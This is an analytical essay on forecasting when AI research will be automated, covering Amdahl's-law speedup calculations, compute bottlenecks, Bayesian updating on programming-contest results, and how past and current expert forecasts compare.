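Suppose coding takes 35% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, to this kind of question:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and N is how many times faster it gets. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the team's speedup is 1 / (0.65 + 0.035), or 1.46. If coding took no time at all, it would be 1 / 0.65, or 1.54, so speeding up coding beyond tenfold would add little.

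To go further, AI has to help with other steps. Say the remaining 65% consists of 30% for designing and interpreting experiments, 20% for waiting while they run, and 15% for meetings and everything else:

| What AI speeds up | Time left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 10 times | 68.5% | 1.46 |
| Coding, to no time at all | 65% | 1.54 |
| Coding 10 times, design and interpretation 2 times | 53.5% | 1.87 |
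| Everything except the wait, 10 times | 28% | 3.6 |
| Everything except the wait, to no time at all | 20% | 5 |

A modest improvement in experiment design and interpretation of results is worth far more than perfecting the coding. AI has also done badly on these steps in tests, and coding contests barely measure them.

Amdahl's law assumes that the team keeps doing the same mix of work. If coding took almost no effort, a lab could instead take on projects that need a lot of code and few chips. Lifland expects some of this shift, and it's one reason he thinks progress after full coding automation could be faster than his model predicts.

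### When experiments run short of chips

The table also holds the wait constant, but the wait will grow if faster researchers submit more experiments to the same chips. If the wait doubles while everything else gets ten times as fast, the speedup drops from 3.6 to 2.1. If the chips were already busy 80% of the time, the lab can run at most 1.25 times as many experiments of the same size, however many AI researchers it has.

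Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A common formula is

output = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

With computing power fixed and the two inputs weighted equally, extra labour multiplies research output by these amounts:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
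|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | About 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is equivalent to a σ of about 0.87, while Kwa uses 1. Lifland told Kwa that the project didn't use 1 because unlimited computing power would then produce unlimited progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, and points out that the ratio of labour to computing changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. Over that range, the two values give fairly similar results, as the table shows.

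A σ near 0 would be a much bigger problem for both models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using two versions of their own model. Labour substitutes easily for computing power in the baseline version, but σ is close to 0 in the version that accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest models.

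The value of extra research labour depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the models. If a lab gets ten times the chips but each experiment also needs ten times as many, it can run no more experiments than before. Extra labour is worth much more if researchers can learn what they need from small models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence and calls it mixed.

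The same review expresses more confidence that ideas won't run out too fast. It cites estimates of r, a measure of the returns to research. When r is above 1, AI researchers improve AI faster than further improvements get harder, so progress accelerates. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though they come from limited data and simplified models.

Other models leave the chip question open. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when AI labour can replace human labour, but explicitly leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes it, along with possible shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for training and running models. Lifland guesses that accounting for data in the AI Futures Model would make its forecast dates slightly later.

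Better research taste can help make up for a shortage of chips, because a lab that picks better experiments learns more from each. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI's taste with that of human experts and expresses the result as a compute multiplier. A multiplier of 3 would mean that the AI learns as much from one chip as a less discerning researcher learns from three. To apply its results to forecasts, *TasteVal* assumes that a given gain in models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings the same improvement in taste in real frontier research as on its own tasks.

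The forecast depends heavily on that assumption. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 had about the same research taste as expert humans. But P-Zero used tasks with verifiable answers, and when Epoch's staff graded open-ended work by hand, they found serious lapses of judgment in newer models.

How fast taste improves largely determines what happens after coding is automated. In the AI Futures Model's median case from December 2025, if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got shorter. With a first doubling of six months, five doublings (a 32-fold increase) would take about 45 months if each took 20% longer than the last, and about 17 months if each took 30% less time.

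### How much a contest win should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to update on a contest result:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the result if the forecast event will happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event won't.

At the start of 2025, a forecaster might have given a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2030. The same forecaster might have given a 60% chance that an AI would win its first programming gold medal in 2025 if automation was coming by the end of 2030, and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so after the medal the odds double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%.

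Now suppose an AI wins another contest in 2027, after AI systems outscored every human in 2026. The forecaster would have expected this either way, and might have put it at 99% if automation is coming by 2030 and 97% if it isn't, a ratio of 1.02. The forecast moves from 33.3% to 33.8%, a negligible change.

A loss in 2027 would look much more informative. With the same numbers, its ratio is 1 to 3, which would cut the forecast from 33% to 14%. But the most likely causes of a loss, such as a crashed server or a new limit on computing power, have little to do with automated research. A forecaster should find out why the system lost before changing the forecast.

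It's also easy to count the same evidence several times. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the IMO, the IOI and the ICPC within a few months of each other in 2025. Multiplying three likelihood ratios of 2 would take the forecaster from 20% to 67%. But after the first medal, the other two were much less surprising. If those two each had a ratio of 1.1, the forecast would reach only 38%.

These ratios are all invented, but a survey of forecasters suggests how large a real one might be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up enough to fit six years' worth (2018 to 2024) into two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. For scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, forecasters'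 estimates rose to 18%. A rise from the superforecasters' 8% to 18% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

If beating researchers at a month of research corresponds to a ratio of only 2.5, then a ratio of 2 for a first contest medal is surely too high.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast of an AI winning a contest is about mathematics rather than programming. In a public exchange in 2022, Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to nearly the same event. It happened in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate, though one outcome doesn't prove that 8% was unreasonable.

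Forecasts of time horizons have also been too low, by a smaller margin. In January, Cotra guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why Cotra abandoned that guess after METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours in February. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours.

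By November, METR estimated GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week on its newer tasks. If that means 40 hours, the January guess was about 0.7 doublings too low, which is less than three months of progress at the recent pace, and the revised guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. The revision therefore seems to have overshot, although stronger models have come out since GPT-6 Astra and Cotra was forecasting results on different tasks.

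The type of task matters at least as much as the date in a time-horizon forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For the same kind of task at 90% reliability, it predicted hours or days, and neither prediction contradicts Cotra's.

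Some forecasters expected the trend to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and guessed that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. In November growth was still about tenfold a year, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The slowdown could still come in 2027.

Forecasts of automated coding have missed in the other direction. *AI 2027* used a milestone called the superhuman coder. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI that a company could run as 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer, on 5% of its computing power. With median settings, one version of the 2025 model reached this milestone in January 2027. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it that December, reached it in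 December 2031. The project broke down the five-year difference:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in chips and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

Most of the delay came from corrections to the older model rather than from disappointing AI progress. That model had overestimated how much partly automated coding would speed up research, in part because of a bug, and had treated labour as the only input to software progress. Both errors concern how coding ability translates into faster research, which a contest win doesn't measure.

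The project has also compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and finds them moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. AI's effect on research speed is further behind the scenario than the other measures are, partly because the project has lowered its estimate of that effect's starting level.

These are only a handful of forecasts, but in them people expected AI to take longer to do well on tests than it did, and they overestimated how soon that would speed up research. Someone forecasting from contest results could easily make both mistakes.

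### What experts expect now

News reports tend to line up expert forecasts as competing dates for the same event. They are mostly about different events:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
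| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano's scenario involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Kokotajlo expects something similar, and thinks current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will disappear quickly once AI does the research. His forecast therefore depends heavily on getting the automation started, and less on fixing every weakness first.

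The AI Futures Project calculated that lengthening the doubling time of horizons from 4 months to 4.5 would delay the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from June to October 2028. Its members' forecasts also depend a good deal on intuition. Lifland guesses that the biggest difference between his view and Kokotajlo's, outside the model, is that Kokotajlo feels progress in coding agents is leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. A third author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

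Since 2001, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, originally by extrapolating computing power and comparing it with the brain. *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026) reports a forecast he made in November. By minimal AGI, Legg means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Most people can't do frontier AI research, so such a system might not be able to either.

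Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis, also of DeepMind, has narrowed his earlier forecast for AGI and proposes a more demanding standard for it, the "Einstein Test".

Erdil doubts that better AI can keep multiplying progress on a fixed supply of chips, but his timeline has also changed a lot. In an earlier interview with Patel, he expected AGI to take another three decades, and *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median at the time as 2055 to 2060. That estimate was for US economic growth above 5% a year, so the gap between it and 2040 doesn't measure how much he changed his mind.

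Legg's and Erdil's forecasts are compatible. AI might handle ordinary cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 while people still do some jobs until 2040, and AI research could be automated at any point in between.
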